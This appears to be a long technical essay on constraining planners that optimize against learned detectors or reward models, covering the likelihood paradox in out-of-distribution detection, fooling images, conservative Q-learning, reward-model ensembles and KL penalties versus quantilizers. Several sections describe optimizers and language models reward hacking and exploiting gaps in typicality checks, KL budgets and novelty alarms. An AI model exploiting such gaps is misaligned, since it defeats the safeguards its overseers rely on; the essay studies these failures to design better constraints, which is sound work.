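In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether low density identifies foreign data. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Then they measured the density Glow assigned to new CIFAR-10 images and to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the log density of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, on average.

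A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) likewise gave 2.958 to new clothing images and 1.833 to handwritten digits (MNIST). The same reversals appeared in two other kinds of generative model, an autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, scoring 0.589 under the CIFAR-10 model. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glow models made almost no difference, so any error was common to the models. A model trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood, so the effect ran in only one direction.

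Nalisnick and colleagues offer an explanation based on variance. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they sit inside CIFAR-10 somewhat as the centre of the normal distribution sits inside its shell. For a simplified version of Glow, a quadratic approximation predicts that the house numbers will have the higher likelihood whatever the model's weights. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, did raise their likelihood. The researchers also suspect that the models capture low-level pixel statistics more than the meaning of the picture.

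A more general account appears in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), which builds on a decomposition that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Write P for the familiar data, Q for the foreign data and p for the model. Then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side must be positive for familiar data to score higher. The KL terms measure how badly the model fits each dataset, and the entropy H measures how spread out a dataset is. Even a good model can score foreign data higher if their entropy is much lower. For example, a model might perfectly match the 1,000-dimensional standard normal distribution, while the foreign data come from the same distribution squeezed to a standard deviation of 0.1. The model fits the foreign data about 1,808 nats worse, but their entropy is about 2,303 nats lower, so they score about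 495 nats higher.

### Testing for the typical set

The remedy in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, is to reject inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. A batch of M inputs passes if

|−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H| ≤ ε

where H is the model's entropy, which they estimate as the average of −log p over the training data. To set ε, they draw many batches from familiar data held back from training and choose a value that nearly all of these batches satisfy. For the standard normal distribution, a single plan passes when |‖x‖² − 1000|/2 is at most ε, so the test accepts the shell and rejects the centre.

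With the CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of familiar batches. This improves on a simple density threshold, but a planner usually has to judge one plan at a time, and the test is weak on very small batches. When the foreign images came from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in other categories, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. An autoregressive model trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same spread of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letter images.

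The test misses these cases because it reduces each input to a single number, its log-density, and accepts anything with the right average. A planner can take advantage of this. If the objective becomes s(x) − α|−log p(x) − H|, with the same detector and the same α as before, the winning plan changes completely:

| Rule | First feature | Each other feature | Log-density compared with an average sample |
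|---|---|---|---|
| Density penalty | 3 | 0 | about 495 nats higher |
| Density threshold at the level of an average sample | 31.6 | 0 | equal |
| Typicality penalty | 31.6 | 0 | equal |
| No planner, ordinary sample | usually −2 to 2 | usually −2 to 2 | usually within 45 nats |

Moving outwards from the centre along the first feature improves both the score and the typicality term until the plan reaches the shell. At that point, the plan's first feature is 31.6 standard deviations from average, which would occur by chance less than once in 10²⁰⁰ samples. The typicality term has therefore made the plan more extreme in the feature that the detector rewards.

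Measuring more than one statistic helps. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, includes both the typicality test and density of states estimation, a method that checks how common an input's values are on several statistics. A check on the largest feature would reject the plan in the table. But if the detector rewarded the sum of all the features, the planner could set every feature to 1. That plan would lie on the shell and have no unusually large feature, but its features would add up to 1,000, while those of an ordinary sample rarely add up to more than 100. To catch it, the designers would have to think of checking the sum too.

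### Density changes with the description

A plan's density also depends on which features are used to describe it. If a set of delivery plans covers 60 kilometres in one to four hours, with every duration equally likely, then all the plans have the same density when measured by duration. But when the same plans are measured by speed, the fastest has a sixteenth of the density of the slowest. This is because the plans that take one to two hours are spread over speeds from 30 to 60 km/h, while the same number of plans, those taking three to four hours, fall between 15 and 20 km/h.

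In general, a reversible change of coordinates f divides the density at x by the factor by which f stretches space there. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this to show that a density value by itself is a poor measure of how unusual a point is. Under mild conditions, some change of coordinates makes the density the same everywhere, so all points look equally normal and the typicality test accepts them all. Other changes can give the points almost any set of densities, including densities that completely reverse the original ranking.

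Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Translating every plan into a space where the reference plans follow a standard normal distribution therefore doesn't make density a reliable measure of how unusual a plan is. A similar problem affects text, where the probability of a passage depends on how a system divides it into units and which wordings it treats as the same.

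Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that looks less contrived, using coloured pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, a few are white, and even fewer are one particular dark grey. Most people would call the white pixels strange. But the black pixels are spread over many shades and the white ones are packed into a small range, so black and white have the same density. Both density scoring and the typicality test flag only the dark grey, even with exact knowledge of the distribution.

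They acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to defeat a density test, and the test can work well when the coordinates happen to suit the purpose. But "low density" is meaningful only relative to a choice of coordinates. In a learned world model, training sets the coordinates, and nothing in ordinary training makes density in those coordinates track danger.

One way to avoid this dependence on coordinates is to score each plan by the ratio p(x)/p_B(x), where p_B is a background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But choosing the background means guessing how anomalies are distributed. Scoring by density alone also involves this guess, because it implicitly assumes a uniform background. For the deliveries, that background could be uniform in duration or in speed, and the choice determines which plans look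 strange.

### OOD detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on a fix. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still treats the likelihood of a deep generative model as an unreliable sign of foreign data. It lists several attempted corrections, including typicality tests, likelihood ratios, and estimates of the local dimension of the data around an input. Local dimension matters because a region can have a high density and still be so thin that it contains almost no probability. Other methods examine the model's internal representation of the input. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* keeps the likelihood as the final score and adjusts the procedure around it, without retraining the model.

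The difficulty may depend on the kind of data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tries to explain why it is rare in tabular data. A plan represented by a few hundred meaningful variables might therefore cause less trouble than an image, though nobody knows whether a future AGI's plans would be more like tabular data or more like images.

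Detectors built on classifiers do well against some foreign datasets and poorly against others. *AOE* (2026) compares detection methods for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. One method, outlier exposure, involves also training the classifier on examples of foreign data. It reached an AUROC of 99.9% against the Tiny ImageNet dataset, but 80.7% against handwritten digits and 76.7% against CIFAR-10. In nearly one in four comparisons with CIFAR-10, the detector scored a familiar image as more unusual than a foreign one. High figures can also mislead, and *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes one inflated gain in detection to dataset identity.

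Li and colleagues go further and argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool, because it isn't trained to recognize whether an input comes from somewhere else. In their view, larger models and more data don't change this, and they find that generative models have limitations of their own. Their argument is strongest for foreign inputs that resemble familiar ones; detectors often do catch gross differences. A planner's worst plans could be of either kind, from molecular smiley faces that are grossly unlike people to a burrito barely changed by a trace of toxin.

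### Novelty as a warning and as part of the objective

The foreign inputs in these benchmarks weren't selected to fool the detector, so the results apply best to a system that uses novelty only as a warning. Such a system chooses a plan by the detector's score alone, then checks the winner's novelty score, and stops the plan or brings in a person if that score raises an alarm. Because the search doesn't favor plans that the novelty score misses, a novelty score that catches 90% of bad plans in general might also catch about 90% of the bad plans that win.

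Once log p(x) or any other novelty score becomes a term in the objective, the planner searches for plans that do well on both that term and the concept detector. Among the bad plans with high detector scores, it therefore favours those that the novelty score misclassifies as familiar. The novelty score's average accuracy is then a poor guide to the outcome, which depends on the worst errors the planner can find. Novelty detectors have failed when people deliberately searched for inputs they would misclassify.

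Boney and colleagues anticipated this problem. They say that an agent planning with a learned model is adversarially attacking its own model, and they warn that a flexible network added to prevent the attack will have weaknesses that planning can also exploit. They expect a denoising autoencoder to avoid this because it learns the gradient of the log-density directly. That seems too optimistic as a general argument, because a learned gradient can also be wrong, and even a correct one vanishes in the gap between two clusters.

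A novelty warning can also become part of the objective unintentionally. If the planner responds to each alarm by proposing its next-best plan, the alarm works as a threshold, and a long enough search will find a bad plan that passes it. The same thing happens more slowly if developers train the planner on which plans set off the alarm, because it can learn to produce plans that don't. To keep novelty as a warning, developers would have to limit retries and leave the alarms out of the planner's training.

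## What happened when planners were penalized for leaving the data

Several fields have long optimized against learned models. Most of them added a typicality term after seeing what the optimizer found without one, so their results give some idea of which problems the term fixes and which it doesn't.

### Images that maximize a score

An image classifier is a simple concept detector, and when an optimizer searches for the image the classifier scores highest, people can inspect the result by eye. The first experiments show what happens without a typicality term. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the ones that score higher. In fewer than 50 generations, it found images of static that a classifier labelled as handwritten digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

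A classifier trained on ImageNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across its 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. The researchers then searched among images built from regular patterns, with the symmetry and repetition that real objects often have. The median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many of the images were still unrecognizable. Making the images share one general property with real ones did not protect the classifier here, and it seems to have made the search more efficient.

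The winning images often contained features that distinguish their class. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a classifier learns only what separates its classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the region occupied by that class's examples. They suggested discounting the classifier's confidence in images with a low probability p(x), but the generative models of the time couldn't handle ImageNet.

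Other researchers wanted realistic images because they hoped to learn what each unit in a network detects. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) describes a range of constraints from weak to strong. The weaker ones are designed by hand. An optimizer can subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image slightly at every step. It can also randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep a high score. These methods suppress the static, but the smoothness penalties also suppress real edges.

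A stronger constraint uses a learned generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a realistic picture. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched for the code whose picture most strongly activated a chosen unit. They added a small penalty on the size of the code and kept each number within a range based on real photographs. The results looked almost like photographs. However, they had picked the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognizable it was.

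They also tested whether the pictures reflected the unit or only the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the pictures for the altered classes came out cut up, miscoloured or blurry. This is good evidence that some of the detector's oddities can still appear in the generator's pictures, at least when they were present throughout the detector's training examples.

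The generator changes which images the optimizer can reach but not how the classifier scores them, so this result doesn't show that the classifier had stopped accepting static. The generator can also add details that the detector doesn't respond to. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture made for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers might add a lawn anyway. *Feature Visualization* warns of this confusion, as does a later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019).

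Stronger generators have since made the pictures clearer without removing this difficulty. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, at similar levels of activation. They asked people to rate how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared idea, from 1 to 4. Direct optimization with a realism constraint averaged 1.92, and a method that adjusts text prompts averaged 1.95. Their own method, which guides a diffusion model towards high activation, averaged 2.92. Only four people rated the pictures, but the gap is large.

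Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that the model really uses. This is a minor drawback when explaining a model's ordinary behaviour, but those patterns may be exactly what a designer needs to find when checking whether a flourishing detector is safe to maximize. It would therefore be wise to run the search without the prior as well.

### Planning with an imperfect world model

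For robots and factories, researchers can run the highest-scoring plan in a simulator and compare the result with the prediction. In 2019 Boney and colleagues tested their denoising penalty on a simulated chemical reactor. The planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour by adjusting three valves. Its world model was a neural network trained on about half a million steps of operation under a hand-designed controller.

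Without the penalty, 10,000 rounds of gradient-based optimization produced a plan with abrupt valve movements. Its predicted results differed widely from those in the simulator, where it broke the pressure limit. With the penalty, predictions and results stayed close, and the plant reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than with the hand-designed controller. The penalized planner could therefore still improve on the behaviour that produced the data.

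The same researchers then tested planners on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed. One planner used the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences and concentrates later samples around the best ones. Another used Adam, which follows gradients. Both used a world model made of several networks. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, later repeated the test with a penalty from an energy-based model.

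| Planner | Penalty | Average return in Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | none | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| Cross-entropy method | denoising error | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Cross-entropy method | energy | 13,052 ± 2,814 |
| Adam | none | failed |
| Adam | denoising error | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

The differences among the three penalized planners are much smaller than the spread, so we can't tell from these figures which penalty is best. Without a penalty, Adam failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. Boney and colleagues had expected a more efficient optimizer to be more likely to exploit the model's errors. In a pole-balancing task, the planner stayed near the data by itself, and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

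Systems that planned with the penalty from the start of training learned quickly. With the energy penalty, a four-legged robot walked reasonably well after 4,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes of experience. But on Half-cheetah, the system with the denoising penalty stopped improving after about ten episodes and never reached the level that the unpenalized ensemble planner reached after 300. The researchers suspect that penalizing unfamiliar movements kept it from exploring.

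Designers also have to choose the penalty's weight. With the cross-entropy method, the denoising experiments used a weight of 0.001 for pole balancing and 2 for Half-cheetah, which is 2,000 times larger. People can tune the weight in a simulator by running plans and measuring the return, but the designers of a powerful AGI couldn't safely run the plans that worry them most.

These experiments also differ from Byrnes's scenario in that the planners had the correct reward function and only their predictions of what would happen were wrong. If an AGI predicted a plan's consequences perfectly but gave the plan a mistaken flourishing score, a penalty on unfamiliar movements would not help unless the plan also looked unfamiliar.

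Larger world models still have this problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tests planners on latent world models, which predict the future in a compressed internal form. As the cross-entropy method optimizes a plan, the predicted cost keeps falling while the true cost levels off or rises. Limiting the range of actions removes only some of the bad plans. The paper proposes a check for such plans. It also describes a related method, ACID, which adds another model's error to the planning cost and has reported gains on four world models.

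Another response is to extend the data to cover the situations the planner reaches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly takes the trajectories a planner finds, corrects them and retrains the world model on them. This aims to reduce the model's errors without discouraging new behaviour, but it requires a way to find out what each plan would really do.

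Retraining may also need many rounds. In the 2014 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit classifier with its fooling images added as a separate class. After 15 rounds those images made up a quarter of the training set, and an evolutionary algorithm could still produce new ones that the classifier labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence. For an ImageNet classifier, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspected that this classifier had learned to tell evolved patterns from photographs, which is much easier than telling them from digits.

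### Sampling whole plans from a diffusion model

Some planners build typicality into the way they generate plans. Diffuser, the system in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022), learns from recorded trajectories. *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024) explains how it works. Diffuser represents each trajectory as a grid, with one column for the state and action at each moment. To plan, it fills a grid with random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, resetting the first state to the current one after each step. A separately trained guide nudges the grid towards higher reward. The robot carries out the first action, then plans again.

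In the ideal case, Diffuser samples from a distribution proportional to p(x)e^(J(x)), where p(x) is the density of recorded trajectories and J(x) is the guide's score. Suppose one feature of the recorded plans follows a standard normal distribution and the guide adds γ points for each unit of it. The guided plans have the same spread, but their average is γ. With γ = 1 they are fairly ordinary, but with γ = 10 they are typically ten standard deviations from the recorded average, so the data keep the plans typical only when γ is small.

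*Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) attributes infeasible plans to errors in the guidance, which push half-finished trajectories away from the data. After each guidance step, its method moves the trajectory back towards a surface fitted locally to the data. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) describes a failure that is a bigger problem for safety work. When the guidance pushes hard to avoid obstacles or other dangers, the plan may satisfy each local safety rule and still be physically impossible for the robot.

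Picking the highest-scoring of many unguided samples doesn't fully solve this either. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) points out that the scoring function measures how desirable a trajectory is in the long run, not whether the robot can carry out its first step, so the top-scoring candidate may begin with an implausible movement. The paper checks feasibility separately.

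*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) reports the opposite problem, that pretrained diffusion planners tend to favour trajectories like those in their training data over new combinations that would solve the task. When a task adds an intermediate goal, they may produce a poor or impossible route. Diffuser, however, can join familiar stretches into trajectories outside its data, which its developers consider an advantage. It probably is one in a maze, but the same ability would allow the heroin plan, because all of that plan's steps are familiar.

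### Lowering scores away from the data

A designer can keep the planner unchanged and train its scoring function to give low scores to anything the data don't support. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this for offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new.

Ordinary Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. It trains this estimate towards the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. If that action is absent from the data, its estimate may be far too high, and no recorded experience corrects it. The error then spreads to the estimates for earlier actions that lead to that state.

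The conservative version adds a term to the training loss. At each state in the records, the algorithm proposes actions, mostly those to which it currently gives high values. The extra term lowers Q for the proposed actions and raises it for the recorded ones, while the ordinary term keeps Q close to its usual target y. Training alternates between these updates and new proposals. If the proposals have fixed probabilities μ(a), and the recorded actions have frequencies β(a), a simple form of the loss has its minimum at

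Q(a) = y(a) − α(μ(a)/β(a) − 1)

where α is the strength of the penalty. An action loses value when the algorithm proposes it more often than it occurs in the records, and gains value when the reverse is true.

For example, a system might learn to make burritos from kitchen records. The standard recipe accounts for 90% of the records and a better recipe for 9%. The remaining 1% use spoiled beans but were mistakenly rated excellent. The algorithm proposes each recipe a third of the time.

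| Recipe | True value | Value learned from ratings | Q when α = 0.2 | Q when α = 0.6 | Q when α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Better | 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Spoiled beans | 0 | 20 | 13.5 | 0.6 | −18.8 |

When α is below about 0.4, the penalty is too weak and the system serves spoiled beans. Above 0.9, the penalty is so strong that the system uses the standard recipe even though its records contain reliable evidence for a better one. The useful range depends on how wrong the ratings are, which can't be determined from the records. If the spoiled-bean ratings averaged 40 instead of 20, α would have to exceed about 1.1 to exclude spoiled beans, so no setting would exclude them and still allow the better recipe.

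For an action that never occurs in the records, β(a) is 0 and the formula gives an unlimited penalty. A neural network softens this because lowering the value of one action also lowers the values of similar ones. How far the penalty spreads therefore depends on which actions the network represents as similar, and the other typicality constraints depend on this too.

Conservative objective models apply the same idea to design, where the aim is to find a high-scoring molecule or robot body, for example, from a fixed set of tested designs. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) trains a scoring network f in a loop. The algorithm starts from tested designs and changes them by gradient ascent to raise f. It then updates f to fit the measured scores while lowering f on the new designs and raising it on the tested ones. This penalizes the network for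 assigning high scores to the designs an optimizer would reach. After training, gradient ascent on f produces the final designs.

This is more targeted than a general penalty on novelty, because the training includes the optimizer's own moves. But the method aims to prevent overestimates only near the data. A different optimizer, or the same one running for many more steps, could reach designs that the training loop never visited. As in Q-learning, the strength of the penalty is a compromise. If it is too weak, f keeps rising while the designs actually get worse. If it is too strong, f falls in every direction away from the tested designs, and the search can't improve on them.

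### Taking the lowest of several reward scores

Developers who train language models against a learned reward can use a pessimistic score from an ensemble of reward models. This can be the lowest score any member gives, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three members give one answer scores of 7, 8 and 9, and another answer 3, 9 and 15. The second answer has the higher average, 9 against 8, but both pessimistic methods rank it lower. Its lowest score is 3 against 7, and subtracting a tenth of the variance reduces its average to 6.6 and the first answer's to about 7.9.

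Coste and colleagues (2023) tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, so they could measure when an answer's score rose but its gold score fell. In best-of-n sampling, which generates many answers and keeps the one that scores highest, both pessimistic rules completely prevented this decline. Optimizing the plain average eventually made answers worse when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

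The pessimistic rules also helped in reinforcement learning, where training changes the language model itself. Their final performance always matched or beat that of a single reward model. But the rules fully prevented the decline only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. Pessimism therefore seems to have reduced but not eliminated the need for a separate typicality constraint.

An ensemble doesn't have to be large to have this effect. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with one network that has three output layers. Both performed about equally well when measured against a gold model, and the single network needed far fewer resources to train. The similar performance suggests that the separate models were not much more independent of each other than the three output layers were.

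In the forty-plan example, scoring each plan by the lowest of five detectors' scores works much better if the detectors' errors are independent. In that case, one of the ten worthless unfamiliar plans wins about once in a thousand searches, compared with seven times in ten for a single detector. If half the variance of the errors on unfamiliar plans is common to all five detectors, a worthless plan wins about one time in seven.

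Image classifiers share some errors. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that about 64% of the images evolved to fool one ImageNet classifier got the same label from another that differed only in its random starting point. Both were at least 99% confident in only about 6% of them, so much of the error was specific to one network. The researchers then evolved images to raise the average confidence of three different networks, and for 231 of the 1,000 classes they found fooling images with an average of at least 90%. The least confident network must have given these images at least 70%, so using the lowest score instead of the average would not have rejected them outright.

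Reward models trained on the same human judgements can share the errors in those judgements. If the people who compared the answers tended to prefer long ones, every model can learn that preference and give needlessly long answers high scores. Experiments with a gold model may understate this problem because they treat the gold model's scores as the truth.

### Newer penalties for reward models

Recent methods use warning signs more specific than disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compresses each answer into a short internal description meant to keep only what is relevant to human preferences. It uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far new answers are from the usual ones in this compressed form, and adds a penalty during training when the answers as a group drift away. The paper argues that this leaves the language model freer to improve than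 existing constraints on its policy do.

This distance, like the Mahalanobis distance that barely separated dogs from cats, depends on which features training has kept. If the preference data never included answers that subtly mislead an expert, for example, the compression may have discarded the features that would reveal them.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) penalizes particular tricks instead of atypicality in general. Its system, Dynalize, looks for patterns of reward hacking in a language model's answers during training and writes a penalty for each pattern. A judge applies the penalties to every new answer, and the system keeps updating the list. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training with these penalties could continue for longer and ended with better answers than training on the reward model alone.

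The researchers also retrained the reward model on the tricks they had discovered, but the hacking continued. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after, so the standard test gave almost no information about whether an optimizer could still exploit the model. Dynalize also has a serious limit, which the paper acknowledges: it can detect a trick only after the language model has used it. That may be acceptable when the result is a bad poem, but it would not help with a plan where even one failure is unacceptable.

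## Staying close to a reference policy: KL penalties and quantilizers

Most of the constraints described so far judge plans one at a time. The KL limits common in language-model training apply to the policy, meaning the probabilities that a system assigns to its possible actions. They keep it close to a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. A KL limit restricts the average log-ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's, while a quantilizer limits the largest ratio. This difference matters a great deal for rare disasters.

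### KL divergence and its two directions

Let ρ(x) be the probability that the reference policy chooses plan x, and π(x) the probability that the new policy does. The KL divergence of π from ρ is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/ρ(x))

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is a sum over plans, weighted by how often the new policy chooses each one, so swapping the two policies usually changes its value.

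In the kitchen from the conservative Q-learning example, the cooks' policy ρ uses the standard recipe 90% of the time, a better one 9% of the time, and spoiled beans 1% of the time. If a new policy π always uses the standard recipe, KL(π‖ρ) is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, but KL(ρ‖π) is infinite because the cooks sometimes do things that π never does. If π instead copies the cooks 99% of the time and otherwise has nanomachines build the burrito, which the cooks never do, KL(π‖ρ) is infinite and KL(ρ‖π) is only about 0.01 nats.

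Developers limit KL(π‖ρ), which is the right direction of the divergence for safety because it penalizes the system only slightly for dropping some of the reference's behavior but heavily for doing what the reference almost never does. The formula uses only ratios of probabilities, so unlike density, it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a penalty of strength β, the system looks for the policy that maximizes

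J(π) = Σ π(x)s(x) − β KL(π‖ρ)

where s(x) is the detector's score. The solution has a simple form. Define

π*(x) = ρ(x)e^(s(x)/β)/Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(x)e^(s(x)/β) over all plans, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(x) = β ln(π*(x)/ρ(x)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for s(x) in the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

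The formula looks like Bayes' rule, with ρ as the prior and e^(s(x)/β) as the likelihood. The system acts as if the scores were evidence about which plan to choose, and β controls how strong that evidence is. If one plan scores β points higher than another, the update multiplies its odds relative to the other plan by e, about 2.7. A plan with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however well it scores, but this rules out few plans in practice because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

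Optimizing a whole distribution over plans with a KL penalty fixes one of the problems with density penalties. In the example with 1,000 normally distributed features, the density reward set 999 of them to exactly zero. With the same detector and β equal to the α used there, the KL-penalized policy produces plans whose first feature averages 3 and whose other 999 features vary as much as they do in ordinary samples. Its KL divergence from the reference is 4.5 nats.

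### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed the quantilizer as a different compromise between copying the reference and maximizing the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the reference distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

A quantilizer with fraction f keeps the highest-scoring plans that together make up a share f of the reference policy's probability. It then samples from these plans in proportion to their reference probabilities. If the lowest-scoring of them would take the total above f, the quantilizer counts only the part of that plan's probability that fits. With f = 1 it imitates the reference, and as f approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring plan that the reference could choose.

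The safety guarantee has a short proof. Let Q(x) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan x. Q(x) equals ρ(x)/f for a plan wholly inside the top fraction, is at most ρ(x)/f for the borderline plan, and is zero for every other plan, so Q(x) ≤ ρ(x)/f for every plan. Summing this bound over all the plans that lead to some event shows that the quantilizer makes the event at most 1/f times as likely as the reference does. Multiplying both sides by a non-negative cost c(x) and summing over all plans shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/f times the reference's, even if the designers don't know what the cost is.

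A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible when no plan may exceed 1/f times its reference probability. To maximize the average under this cap, a planner should raise the best plan to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which produces the quantilizer. A policy that breaks the cap has a weaker guarantee on expected cost. If it makes some plan t times as likely as the reference policy does, where t is more than 1/f, all of the reference policy's expected cost might come from that plan, which would make the new policy's expected cost t times as large.

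KL penalties and quantilizers treat an extreme score differently, as the kitchen example shows. The learned ratings there were 5 for the standard recipe, 8 for the better one and 20 for spoiled beans, whose true value is 0.

| Policy | Standard recipe | Better recipe | Spoiled beans | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9% | 1% | 5.2 |
| KL penalty, β = 10 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 5.1 |
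| KL penalty, β = 5 | 71% | 13% | 16% | 4.6 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 5% | 2% | 93% | 0.4 |
| Quantilizer, f = 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 7.2 |
| Quantilizer, f = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

No value of β improves on the reference here, because the inflated rating makes the probability of spoiled beans rise faster than that of the better recipe. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so raising that rating from 20 to 2,000 would change nothing. But it still serves spoiled beans ten times as often as the cooks do, which is the most the bound allows, and with a smaller fraction it would serve only spoiled beans. The bound is useful only when the reference very rarely causes the harm.

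### What a limit of 4.6 nats permits

Suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. Each plan it might choose is 100 times as likely as under the reference, so its KL divergence from the reference is ln 100, about 4.6 nats.

A designer might conclude that any policy within 4.6 nats of the reference is about as safe, but it isn't. Consider a policy that causes the disaster with probability p and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. With ε for the reference's probability of disaster, its KL divergence is

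p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

When ε is one in a million, the KL divergence reaches 4.6 nats at a p of about 38%, which is about 3,800 times the quantilizer's maximum. The disaster is then 380,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, but that ratio enters the KL divergence only as its logarithm, about 12.9, multiplied by 0.38.

Using the allowance this way raises the optimizer's expected score if the detector overrates the disaster. If all other plans have the same score, then under a KL penalty the disaster's probability reaches 38% when it scores about 13.3β more than they do, and 99.8% when it scores 20β more.

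A KL limit protects better against moderate errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a general inequality to show that if a quantity is normally distributed under the reference, with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the reference can raise its average by more than σ√(2K). If the detector's error is normally distributed, a limit of 4.6 nats therefore keeps the average overestimate to at most about 3σ. The bound can fail badly when errors have heavier tails.

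The quantilizer's extra safety lowers the average score only a little when scores are well behaved. For example, if scores under the reference policy follow a standard normal distribution, the best policy within 4.6 nats of the reference averages 3.03 and the quantilizer averages 2.67.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. A disaster can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples from the reference, so it is at most n times as likely as under the reference. With n = 100, the average score is 2.51, slightly below the quantilizer's.

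### Repeated choices

The guarantee covers one use of the quantilizer. If an AI quantilizes a thousand separate decisions with f = 0.01, and the reference has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each, the total risk could rise from 0.1% to about 9.5%, which is still within a factor of 100 of the reference's risk.

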